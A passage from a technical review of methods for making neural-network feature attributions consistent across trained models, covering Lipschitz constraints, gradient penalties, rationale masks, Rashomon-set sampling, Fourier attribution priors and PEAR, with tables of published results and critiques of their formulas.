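Networks that rely on different features can satisfy the same bound. In the example with identical features, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all fit the records. Their norms are 1, 0.71 and 1, so all three models are 1-Lipschitz. The choice between them depends on the loss. A loss that rewards the largest possible gap between the two classes' scores would maximise w₁ + w₂. Under the bound, the maximum is at (0.71, 0.71), which weights the two features equally.

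Serrurier and colleagues prove a much more general result for a loss of this kind. The loss corresponds to an optimal transport problem, which pairs the examples of one class with those of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If a network minimises the loss exactly, its gradient at almost every example lies along the line to that example's partner in the other class. The data determine the pairing, so two networks that both reached an optimum with the same pairing would have parallel gradients at those examples, whatever their seeds. Real training only approximates the optimum, and the theorem does not bound how far the gradients of two approximate solutions can diverge. The experiments mainly test other properties. The trained networks' gradient maps are less noisy than those of ordinary networks and match human annotations of ImageNet photographs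 better, which is evidence that the maps are plausible.

### Agreement between networks trained on different folds

*Representativity & Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Fel and Vigouroux, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on Lipschitz constraints and the consistency of attributions across networks. Fel and Vigouroux split a dataset into five blocks and trained five networks of the same architecture, leaving out a different block each time. For each image, they compared the attribution from the network that had not trained on it with the attributions from the four that had.

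They sorted the distances between attributions into two groups. S⁼ contains the distances for pairs in which both networks classified the image correctly, and S≠ those for pairs in which exactly one did. They ignored pairs in which both were wrong. *Mean Generalizability* (MeGe) uses only the first group:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + mean distance in S⁼).

*Relative Consistency* (ReCo) measures how well a threshold γ can separate the two groups:

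ReCo = max over γ of [TPR(γ) + TNR(γ) − 1].

Here TPR(γ) is the share of distances below γ that belong to S⁼, and TNR(γ) is the share of distances above γ that belong to S≠. The usual true positive and true negative rates would instead divide by the sizes of S⁼ and S≠. If the smallest distance belonged to S⁼, setting γ just above it would probably give a score of at least 0.2 under the published formula at the accuracies in this experiment. Some of the published scores are near 0.1, so the code may have used the usual rates.

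Only MeGe measures agreement between networks. If every distance in S⁼ were 0.6 and every distance in S≠ were 0.7, ReCo would be a perfect 1 because a threshold could separate the two groups, even though networks that were both right would agree only weakly. If all the attributions were identical, no threshold could separate the groups, and ReCo would be 0 despite perfect agreement. Fel and Vigouroux designed ReCo this way because they consider it a fault for two different predictions to have the same explanation.

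The CIFAR-10 experiment compared ResNet-18 networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, all with accuracies of 78 ± 4%. The attribution methods included SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradients of noisy copies of an image; Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which score image regions using the last convolutional layer; and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

| Attribution method | MeGe, ResNet-18 | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
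|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (absolute value) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Both scores were higher for the 1-Lipschitz networks with every method except Grad-CAM++, for which both were much lower. The gain in ReCo was very large for gradient-based methods, but the gain in MeGe, which measures agreement, was smaller.

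The MeGe scores are also inconsistent with the distance that Fel and Vigouroux describe, which is one minus the absolute value of Spearman's ρ. That distance can't exceed 1, so MeGe can't fall below 0.5, but two of the ResNet-18 scores do. A MeGe of 0.45 implies a mean distance of 1.22. They must therefore have computed a different distance. The one they describe depends only on ranks, so smaller gradients could not reduce it. But if the one they computed depends on the size of the attributions, part of the gain in MeGe could be due to shrinkage. ReCo is less exposed to this problem because multiplying all the distances by a constant leaves it unchanged.

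Even if we take the scores at face value, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint. The 1-Lipschitz networks had only three convolutional layers and one dense layer, while ResNet-18 is much deeper. The comparison didn't include a small network without the constraint, which might have done just as well. The accuracies are also low for this dataset. Joo and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94%, so networks at 78% would belong to the same Rashomon set as that network only if the tolerance were about 16 percentage points.

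Fel and Vigouroux varied the folds as well as the seeds. Any two of their networks shared three of the five blocks, so a quarter of each network's training images were missing from the other's training set. This is a harder test than changing the seed alone, but it mixes the effect of different data with that of randomness in training.

### Keeping one network's attributions stable

More of the research on smoothness compares attributions for two slightly different inputs to one network. Chen and colleagues wanted to stop an attacker from changing an image imperceptibly so that the label stays the same but the attribution changes. Their *robust attribution regularisation* minimises

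ℓ(x, y) + λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

where the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. The integrated gradients here start from the original input x and divide the change in the loss between x and x′ among the features. Each training step first searches for the x′ that makes the attribution largest, then updates the weights to reduce the loss and that attribution.

The norm keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling out. If one pixel contributes +5 to the change in the loss and another contributes −5, the loss stays the same, but the norm is 10. With a plain sum instead of the norm and λ = 1, the method becomes standard adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst nearby input. Approximating the integral by the gradient at x alone reduces the method to the input-gradient penalty.

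Chen and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on four image datasets. They attacked the attributions of correctly classified test images and measured the overlap between the top 100 pixels (1,000 for the Flower dataset) before and after the attack. The table gives the results for their variant that combines the sum and the norm.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust attribution | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, adversarial training | Overlap, robust attribution |
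|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 47% | 63% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.9% | 85.4% | 39% | 46% | 72% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.6% | 95.7% | 54% | 69% | 74% |
| Flower | 86.8% | 82.4% | 8% | 56% | 66% |

Attributions became much more stable, although adversarial training alone produced a large part of the gain on three of the datasets. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point only on MNIST, and by more than five on Fashion-MNIST, although Chen and colleagues call the loss very small. At a tolerance of ε = 0.01 in the error rate, every network except the MNIST one would fall outside the Rashomon set of its ordinary counterpart.

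The training also failed to minimise the penalty. On MNIST it typically stopped with a loss of about 1 and an attribution norm between 10 and 20, and training was very unstable for deeper networks. Chen and colleagues suspect the second derivatives or the architecture. This is a problem for consistency across networks, because runs that stop well short of the minimum may stop in different places.

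Joo and colleagues had more success at keeping accuracy. Their method penalises both the Euclidean and the cosine distance between the gradients at an input and at a randomly perturbed copy. They chose settings that cost at most about one percentage point of accuracy, then measured the average cosine similarity between the input gradients of original and noisy test images:

| Training of ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 similarity | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 similarity |
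|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.724 | 79.0% | 0.790 |
| Hessian penalty | 93.3% | 0.864 | 78.9% | 0.830 |
| Euclidean distance only | 93.3% | 0.908 | 78.0% | 0.913 |
| Euclidean and cosine distance | 93.0% | 0.931 | 78.0% | 0.942 |

They also built up each image from a blank one, adding pixels in the order of their attribution scores, and recorded the network's average probability for the correct class. On CIFAR-10, this average was 40.8% with ordinary training and 53.4% with both penalties. The increase suggests that the attributions are more faithful, but the two networks may also differ in how they handle partly blank images.

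When Joo and colleagues gave the cosine penalty too much weight, the attributions highlighted the edges whatever the image contained. These attributions scored very high on similarity, but adding pixels in order of attribution raised the probability of the correct class much less. If several networks all degenerated this way, their attributions would agree almost perfectly.

### From nearby inputs to other networks

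Two networks can each have stable attributions and still disagree with each other. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so no attack can change its input gradients. The models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on savings and credit history therefore both have stable attributions, but they rank the two features in opposite orders.

Minimising the robust attribution objective would not remove this disagreement. Chen and colleagues prove that for a one-layer network, when every feature may change by up to η, their objective with λ = 1 has the same effect as adding η(|w₁| + |w₂|) inside the loss. This absolute-value penalty is the same for every split of a given total into non-negative weights. Chen and colleagues also suggest that robust attribution may help remove spurious correlations, because their intuition is that a network cannot reliably attribute its output to such correlations.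 A linear model that relies entirely on a shortcut is a counterexample, since its attributions are completely stable.

Smoothness can help with a different kind of disagreement. Suppose two networks give the same output at x and at x + h, and the slope of each changes by at most M per unit of input. The difference between their outputs is zero at both points, so its slope must be zero somewhere in between. Their slopes at x can then differ by at most 2Mh, which is 0.1 when M = 0.1 and the data points are 0.5 apart. This limit on M would rule out the earlier example of adding sin(2πx), whose slope changes by up to 39 per unit. A bound on the slope alone is weaker, because two 1-Lipschitz networks can agree at both points and still have slopes of 1 and −1 at x.

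With many features, the argument applies only along directions in which the data contain neighbouring points. If savings and credit history always rise and fall together, smoothness cannot determine how a network divides its reliance between them. We should therefore expect smoothness penalties to reduce erratic differences between gradients, but not necessarily those that arise because correlated features can replace each other.

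### A test with a known irrelevant signal

Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues provide some evidence for the first half of that expectation in a 2023 workshop paper, *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*. They constructed protein sequences of 40 amino acids and knew which positions mattered in each. In one task, a sequence belonged to the positive class if it contained a run of at least six amino acids from a particular set. Every sequence, whatever its class, also contained a distractor of six amino acids that mixed members of the set with others. The remaining positions were random.

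They kept networks that classified the test sequences perfectly and whose accuracy did not change when the distractor was removed. They then measured what share of the k highest-scoring positions belonged to the true signal, where k is the signal's length. The scores below are averages over five convolutional networks and 50 test sequences, and a range covers three such tasks.

| Training method | Input gradient | Integrated gradients |
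|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.41–0.45 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Dropout | 0.32–0.39 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Weight decay | 0.45–0.52 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Random noise added to inputs | 0.79–0.82 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Without regularisation, most of the top positions in the input gradient were irrelevant, even though the networks had learned the right rule. Adding noise to the inputs during training nearly doubled the score, and adversarial training made it almost perfect. Weight decay, which penalises the size of the weights, helped little. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the published rows for two noise levels differ in only one entry, and those for two strengths of adversarial training are identical.

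Adebayo and colleagues did not test an input-gradient penalty, but input noise has a similar effect in a simple case. With squared-error loss and small noise of variance σ², treating the network as locally linear gives an expected loss of (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖², where the second term penalises the squared input gradient of the output. The correspondence is only approximate for the protein networks, which used cross-entropy and sometimes quite large noise.

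The test compared each network's attributions with the true signal, not with those of other networks, but the scores still set a minimum for consistency between networks. If two networks each place a share q of their top k features among the same k positions, their top-k overlap is at least 2q − 1. This minimum is 0.98 for adversarial training, between 0.58 and 0.64 for noise, and zero or close to it for the input gradients of networks without regularisation. Switching to integrated gradients without changing the training guarantees an overlap of at least 0.66.

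In the protein test, only one signal predicts the label, so every accurate network has to rely on it. Any disagreement between their input gradients would wrongly suggest that they rely on different features, and regularisation can remove that disagreement without changing which features they use. The test doesn't cover cases like the bank's records, where two networks may really rely on different features.

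Testing that case would require training two pools of networks from the same seeds on data with interchangeable features, one pool with a gradient penalty and one without. Researchers would then match the pools on accuracy and compare feature rankings on inputs where the networks predict the same label. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for input-gradient penalties or Lipschitz constraints.

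## Penalising attributions to chosen features

A limit on the size of all input gradients doesn't determine which of two interchangeable features a network uses, but a person who knows the task can choose between them. A loan officer may know, for example, that credit history is a poor guide for recent immigrants, even though it predicts repayment in the bank's records. A person can supply this knowledge for training as a *rationale mask*, an annotation of which parts of an input are relevant or which are irrelevant. The loss then includes a penalty that grows with the weight the attributions give to the irrelevant parts.

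### The loss in *Right for the Right Reasons*

The best-known version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For a single training example, their loss is

−ln p(y) + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ ln p(k))² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The second is the explanation penalty, weighted by λ₁. Here Aⱼ is 1 if the mask marks feature j as irrelevant for this example and 0 otherwise, so the term penalises only the gradients of irrelevant features. The last term is weight decay on the network's weights θ.

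The mask can differ between examples, and it is all zeros for an unannotated example. If every entry is 1, the method penalises all features, much as double backpropagation does. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and it should often be small far from the decision boundary. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since annotators make mistakes.

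The penalty differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes, which worked best in practice. With two classes, if s is the network's score and p the probability of repayment, the gradient of ln p + ln(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)∇s. If the mask marks credit history as irrelevant for the applicant from the double backpropagation example, with weights (2, 1) and p = 0.73, the penalty before multiplying by λ₁ is (1 − 1.46)² × 1², or about 0.21. At p = 0.99 it would be 0.96, whereas the squared gradient of the loss would be only 0.0001 if the applicant repaid. So a network can't reduce this penalty by becoming more confident. At p = 0.5, however, the penalty is zero whatever the weight on credit history, so it is weakest for borderline applicants, for whom a small change in credit history could reverse the decision.

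Choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data doesn't work if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. In most of their experiments this meant λ₁ = 1000. A value ten times larger or smaller made little difference to accuracy, but with a much larger value the network did no better than random guessing.

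### Experiments with known shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on small networks with two hidden layers. One dataset consisted of artificial 5×5-pixel images in which two rules predicted the label equally well. In one class, all four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. With ordinary training, networks consistently learned the corner rule across random initialisations. When the mask marked the corners as irrelevant, they learned the top-row rule instead.

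Anyone who sampled the Rashomon set by changing the seed would have found networks that agreed closely on this dataset, and would not have learned that another accurate solution existed.

The switch required annotations for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, though 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images. Over a wide range of penalty weights and numbers of annotations, the networks used a mixture of the two rules. Two teams with the same mask but different values of λ₁ could therefore get different attributions.

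The other tests measured what happened when a shortcut stopped working:

- In Iris-Cancer, each example combined measurements of a flower with measurements of a tumour, and both predicted the label. An unpenalised network was 92% accurate on average over 350 random splits, but only 81% accurate after Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test data. With a mask on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.
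- In Decoy MNIST, every handwritten digit had a grey square in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The unpenalised network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% accurate in the test. With a mask on the squares, test accuracy matched that of the same architecture on ordinary MNIST, which was 96%.

On ordinary MNIST the network reached 98% accuracy in training, so ignoring the square probably lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points on data where the shortcut works. At a tolerance of ε = 0.01 in the error rate, the masked network might fall just outside the Rashomon set of the network that uses the square. This doesn't count against the mask here, because using the shortcut raises accuracy on the training data.

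A similar penalty did less well in a later test on Decoy MNIST. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) used a different small network and took the gradient of its output rather than of the summed log-probabilities. The penalty raised average accuracy across groups of test images from 64% to 92%, but accuracy in the worst group was only 85%. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

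### What a mask leaves open

A mask makes networks agree about the features it marks, provided training reduces the penalty. It doesn't determine how they divide their reliance among the other features. Suppose savings, credit history and income are interchangeable in the bank's records, so that a linear model fits whenever its three weights add up to 1. A mask on credit history sets the second weight to zero, but (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and every mixture of the two still fit. Without weight decay or another term that favours one of these solutions, savings may rank first in one network's attributions and income in another's.

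A mask can raise agreement scores without making networks agree more about the remaining features. If it keeps one of five features out of every network's top three, the average overlap expected by chance between two networks' top threes rises from 60% to 75%, because both are drawn from the same four features. A study of masks and cross-network consistency would need to allow for this, or measure agreement only on the features outside the mask. In Decoy MNIST, the mask covers only 16 of the 784 pixels, and a reader of the attributions would look at the other 768.

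Ghitu and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, penalising some of them can lead the network to rely more heavily on the others. Networks trained with an incomplete mask might then all rely on the same shortcut, one that the annotator missed.

### Finding another explanation

Often nobody knows which features are irrelevant. For this situation, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called *find-another-explanation*, which builds the masks automatically:

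1. Train a network with an empty mask.
2. For each training example, mark the features whose gradients are at least a fraction c of the largest gradient. Ross and colleagues often used c = 0.67, which marked 2 to 5% of the gradient components.
3. Train another network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the features that the new network uses to the mask, and repeat.

The procedure stops when accuracy falls or the attributions no longer change. An expert can then inspect the series and choose the network with the most sensible attributions.

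On the artificial images, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule. The third had noisy gradients and did no better than guessing, as expected with only two rules available. But Ross and colleagues had raised λ₁ to a million for that network, and they warn that such a large penalty may itself have ruined the accuracy.

In the Iris-Cancer series, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements and had high training accuracy but low test accuracy. Later networks had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the baseline without any human annotation, but by the end of the series some networks were using the grey squares again. The third dataset contained newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, which an ordinary network classified with 94% accuracy. Along that series, the words with the largest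 gradients changed but mostly remained intuitive. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

Ross and colleagues conclude that accuracy stays high even when the decision boundary shifts a lot, perhaps because real data contain much redundant information. This seems fair for training accuracy, but the unstable test accuracy on the newsgroups suggests that some of the alternatives did worse on new data. If so, they would not belong to a Rashomon set defined by test loss.

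They also suggest that once the procedure stops, it has covered the possible models, but the example with two identical features is a counterexample. With a little weight decay, the first model has weights of about (0.5, 0.5). The two gradients are equally large, so the procedure marks both features. The next model has smaller weights in the same proportion. Its attributions have not changed, so the procedure stops without finding (1, 0) or (0, 1), although both fit the records perfectly.

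Later methods train several networks at the same time and penalise the similarity of their gradients directly. One such penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' input gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. For two linear models with non-negative weights that fit the identical features, the only perpendicular pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), so minimising this penalty gives the models that the sequential procedure misses. If negative weights are allowed, (0.75, 0.25) and (−0.5, 1.5) are also perpendicular and also fit. Weight decay would favour (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose squared weights add up to 2 instead of 3.1.

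Training for diversity helps someone who wants consistency because it gives a lower bound on how much the attributions of accurate networks can differ.

### Sampling models by their attributions

Training a new network for every alternative model takes a lot of computation. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, instead start from one trained model and change its inputs. If f is the trained model and m rescales or shifts a feature, then f(m(x)) is a new model with the same weights. Their algorithm changes one feature at a time, in growing steps, and keeps each new model whose loss is within ε of the original's.

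Li and colleagues score each feature by *permutation importance*, the increase in loss after shuffling that feature's values among the examples. This gives one score per feature for the whole dataset rather than an attribution for each prediction. The width of the range of a feature's scores across the sampled models shows how much its importance can change within the accuracy tolerance. To compare sampling methods, they add up these widths for all features.

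One test with a known answer used models trained to solve quadratic equations from the coefficients a, b and c. The importance scores for the exact formula are 17.6, 13.5 and 0.8 respectively. The ranges the algorithm found contained these values for three types of model, including a random forest that fitted the data less well than the two neural networks.

They also compared methods on data about reoffending, credit, breast cancer and shopping coupons, at tolerances from 0.01 to 0.15. TreeFARMS, a method that lists every good sparse decision tree, found the widest ranges for single features. Li and colleagues' sampler came second, but it found the widest ranges for interactions between pairs of features. Training networks from random initial weights was an inefficient way to sample, because most of them missed the tolerance when it was strict. TreeFARMS returned more than 20,000 trees on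 the reoffending data at a tolerance of 0.1, but larger samples didn't generally give wider ranges.

*Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, the version accepted at the AISTATS 2026 conference, reports ranges comparable to or wider than those of exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, using up to about 100 times fewer models.

Rescaling one feature at a time can underestimate the range of weights when features can replace each other. In the linear model with weights (0.5, 0.5) on two identical features, changing only the first weight gives a squared-error loss of (w₁ − 0.5)², so a tolerance of 0.01 allows w₁ to vary from 0.4 to 0.6. But if w₂ changes to compensate, w₁ can take any value from 0 to 1 with zero loss, an interval five times as wide. Ranges from this kind of search are therefore best read as minimum estimates, especially for correlated features.

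### Looking beyond the gradient at one point

Like double backpropagation, the original mask penalty constrains input gradients only at the training inputs. If the irrelevant feature x is always 0 or 1 in the training data, a term such as (1 − cos πx)/2, which rises from 0 to 1 as x does, adds nothing to the penalty because its gradient is zero at both values. Several variants replace the input gradient with an attribution computed over more than one point.

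Rieger and colleagues (2020) penalise scores from *contextual decomposition*. At every layer, this method splits each activation into a sum of two parts, one from a chosen group of features and one from everything else, and passes both through the network. The first part at the output is the group's score, which the penalty pushes towards a target such as zero. Because the score belongs to a group, a person can mask a whole object in a photograph without working out what each pixel contributes.

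Erion and colleagues use *expected gradients*, which average integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where x′ is a training example and α is uniform between 0 and 1. For the cosine term at x = 1, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1 and a baseline of 1 gives a score of 0. If the two values are equally common in the data, the expected gradient is 0.5, and a penalty on it would detect the feature. During training, a small random sample of baselines and path positions replaces the full average, so the penalty costs little more than an ordinary gradient penalty. Erion and colleagues call any such term an *attribution prior*. The target can be something other than a mask. For gene data, one of their priors favours similar scores for genes that a biological network connects.

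Ghitu and colleagues keep the input gradient but penalise its largest value in a region around each training example. Their loss is

ℓ(x, y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖,

where m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the maximum is over all changes ξ with a norm below r. Only the irrelevant features change. For the cosine term, a radius of 0.5 exposes slopes up to 1.57, but a radius of 0.1 exposes slopes only up to 0.49, so the method depends on a sensible choice of r.

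If the penalised gradient stays below δ throughout the region, changing the irrelevant features by a distance of at most r changes the output by at most δr. This follows from integrating the gradient along the straight line between the two inputs. Ghitu and colleagues publish a looser bound, δr(1 + r/2). Their proof assumes that a function with small slopes also has small second derivatives, which is false for a function with tiny, rapid ripples. The bound δr doesn't depend on that assumption.

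Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, but it can be approximated in three ways. The first tries random changes to the irrelevant features and keeps the worst. The second searches for the worst change by gradient steps, as an adversarial attack does. Both can miss the true maximum. The third uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a range and computes a guaranteed upper limit on the gradient.

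All three procedures, as published, measure how far the gradient in the region differs from the gradient at x, whereas the loss above contains the gradient itself. A penalty on the difference alone would be zero for a linear model that relied entirely on the shortcut. The implementation presumably also penalises the gradient at x, but this isn't clear from the description.

### Results of worst-case guidance

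Ghitu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test examples where the network does worst. A network that relies on a shortcut usually scores poorly on the group where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty at x | Random search | Gradient search | Interval bound |
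|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22 | 85 | 89 | 90 | 95 |
| Decoy DERM (skin images with added patches) | 48 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 78 |
| Decoy IMDB (film reviews with an added word) | 0 | 65 | 74 | 83 | – |
| ISIC (skin cancer) | 52 | 63 | 78 | 67 | 72 |
| Plant (leaf images) | 53 | 65 | 66 | 79 | 82 |

The worst-case penalties did better than the penalty at x on all five datasets, although on Decoy DERM and Plant the random search gained only a point or two. The ISIC test uses a shortcut that Rieger and colleagues had studied. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which ordinary networks learn to treat as a sign of no cancer.

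Weight decay complicates these comparisons. Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training examples with masks while leaving weight decay at its tuned value. On Decoy MNIST, this did not affect the accuracy of the penalty at x, the gradient search or two methods that limit how much the output can change. Changing the weight decay made a large difference. Part of the apparent benefit of masks may therefore come from weight decay, which uses no information about the shortcut. The evidence for the interval method is more convincing, since it used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST and failed only when all masks were missing. But its accuracy dropped quickly when the number of layers changed.

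The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most harm because they also penalised relevant features. Slightly misplaced masks were harmful too, but masks that were too small had little effect on the worst-case methods.

On a sixth dataset, Salient ImageNet, the worst-case method changed what a network was sensitive to without reducing accuracy. Ordinary training and the gradient search both reached 99.1% accuracy, but the gradient search raised a measure of sensitivity to relevant pixels compared with irrelevant ones from 48 to 69. The penalty at x raised it only to 52 and reduced accuracy to 95.5%. The figures have no reported spread over runs, and the test set may have been very small, because the published accuracies all match whole numbers of errors out of 112.

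Ghitu and colleagues also computed how much the gradients of the irrelevant features could vary within the region. On Decoy MNIST, this fell from about 500 with ordinary training to 4.4 with the penalty at x and 0.9 with the interval bound. The 0.9 is unsurprising because the interval method trains on the same kind of bound that the measure uses.

The spread in accuracy between runs hints at whether networks trained the same way rely on the same features. On the leaf images, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 10 percentage points with ordinary training, 21 with the penalty at x, 29 with the random search and 1 with the interval bound. With the penalty at x, some networks probably learned to ignore the background while others still relied on it, even though all had the same masks. The small spread for the interval method is encouraging, but networks can have equal accuracy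 in every group and still use different parts of the leaf.

### A prior that increased agreement between seeds

None of these experiments measured whether attributions were consistent across networks. Ross and colleagues checked whether the gradients fell outside the mask and whether accuracy held when the shortcut changed. Ghitu and colleagues measured group accuracy and each network's sensitivity to masked features. Erion and colleagues' image experiment tested how smooth one network's attributions were and how robust that network was to noise. These results don't show that two networks trained with the same penalty would rank the remaining features alike.

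*Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) compares networks trained from different random initial weights. The networks predict from a stretch of DNA whether a particular protein binds to it, or how open the DNA is. Proteins recognise short patterns called motifs, about 6 to 20 letters long, so an attribution that jumps up and down from one letter to the next is probably noise. To penalise such attributions, a person only has to specify a minimum motif length, not mark where the motifs are.

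The penalty is computed from the input gradients along the sequence. A Fourier transform splits these gradients into slow and fast oscillations, and the penalty grows with the fraction of their total size that comes from oscillations too fast for a real motif. Because the penalty depends on a fraction, a network can't lower it by shrinking all its gradients, as it could with several penalties on gradient size.

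Tseng and colleagues measured agreement using DeepSHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks, and a score called continuous Jaccard similarity. The table shows their results for networks that predict a yes-or-no label. Each accuracy is the highest from 30 random initialisations.

| Prediction task | Accuracy without prior | Accuracy with prior | Similarity across seeds without prior | Similarity across seeds with prior |
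|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 binding | 88.0% | 88.3% | 95.6 | 134.3 |
| GATA2 binding | 85.5% | 86.2% | 105.8 | 140.5 |
| Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 binding | 84.6% | 85.4% | 107.0 | 129.0 |
| Open DNA in K562 cells | 90.0% | 90.4% | 121.1 | 197.5 |

Similarity rose by 21 to 63%, and accuracy improved slightly. For networks that predict a detailed binding profile instead of a label, similarity rose by 6 to 22%. The prior also made networks trained on 1% of the data more similar to networks trained on all of it, raising the similarity score for SPI1 profiles from 78 to 233.

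This is direct evidence that an explanation penalty can increase consistency across networks without reducing accuracy. Consistency also increased for an attribution method other than the penalised one, since the penalty acted on input gradients and the comparison used DeepSHAP. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The scores are well above 1, so they can't be fractions of a perfect match, and it is unclear how close a score of 134 is to complete agreement.

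As in the test with artificial protein sequences, some of the gain may come from removing noise around motifs that the networks already relied on. Other results suggest that the attributions also shifted to more relevant positions. In the profile networks for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2, the share of importance that fell on binding sites from an independent experiment rose from 69% to 79%. A motif search on the attributions also found two known Nanog motifs that it had missed without the prior. Changing those motifs in the input and recording each network's output would test more directly whether the networks rely on them.

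The method needs features with a natural order, such as letters along a DNA strand. Many biological datasets are tables of molecules with no such order, and their attributions remain unstable between seeds. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* found that molecules with a high SHAP score in one training run could rank below the median in another. The bank's records also lack a natural order, because no ordering of savings, age and loan duration would make neighbouring features deserve similar scores.

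## Training for agreement between explanations

Some penalties train a network so that its explanation matches another explanation. They don't require a person who knows which features are irrelevant, as a rationale mask does, or features with a natural order, as the prior for DNA sequences does. The penalty encourages explainer agreement if the other explanation comes from a different attribution method applied to the same network, and cross-network consistency if it comes from a different network.

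### Two attribution methods on one network

PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), a method from 2023, trains a network so that different attribution methods give similar explanations of its predictions. At each training step, it computes the input gradient and integrated gradients for the training examples and adds a penalty that grows as the two attributions diverge. Both attributions are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce the penalty.

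PEAR measures agreement with two correlations: Spearman's, which compares ranks, and Pearson's, which compares the scores themselves. If the scores for bank networks A and B were two attributions for a single network, their Pearson correlation would be −0.06. If c₁ and c₂ are the two correlations, the penalty is

Ω = −[μc₁ + (1 − μ)c₂].

The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the correlations, and λ sets the weight of the whole penalty. The formula as first published lacks a minus sign, so minimising the total would push the attributions apart. Agreement rose in the experiments, so the code presumably used the right sign.

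A small change in a feature's score usually leaves its rank the same, so the derivative of the rank is zero and training can't use it to adjust the network. PEAR therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the scores. A simple version, which differs from PEAR's formula, starts at 1 and adds a number between 0 and 1 for every other feature. That number approaches 1 as the other feature's score rises further above the score of the feature being ranked. With the sigmoid function and a smoothing width of 0.1, savings in network A has a soft rank of 1.16 instead of 1, mostly because loan duration has a fairly close score.

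Neither correlation depends on the overall size of the scores, so a network can't lower this penalty just by shrinking its gradients.

### Results on tabular data

PEAR was tested with six attribution methods on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, using networks with three hidden layers of 100 units. On California Housing, by one measure, agreement between the input gradient and integrated gradients, the pair that the penalty targets, rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. The second result is more informative because it suggests that the network itself became easier to explain consistently.

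The gain cost some accuracy. The table gives average test accuracy in percent, with μ = 0.75.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | PEAR, λ = 0.5 | PEAR, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

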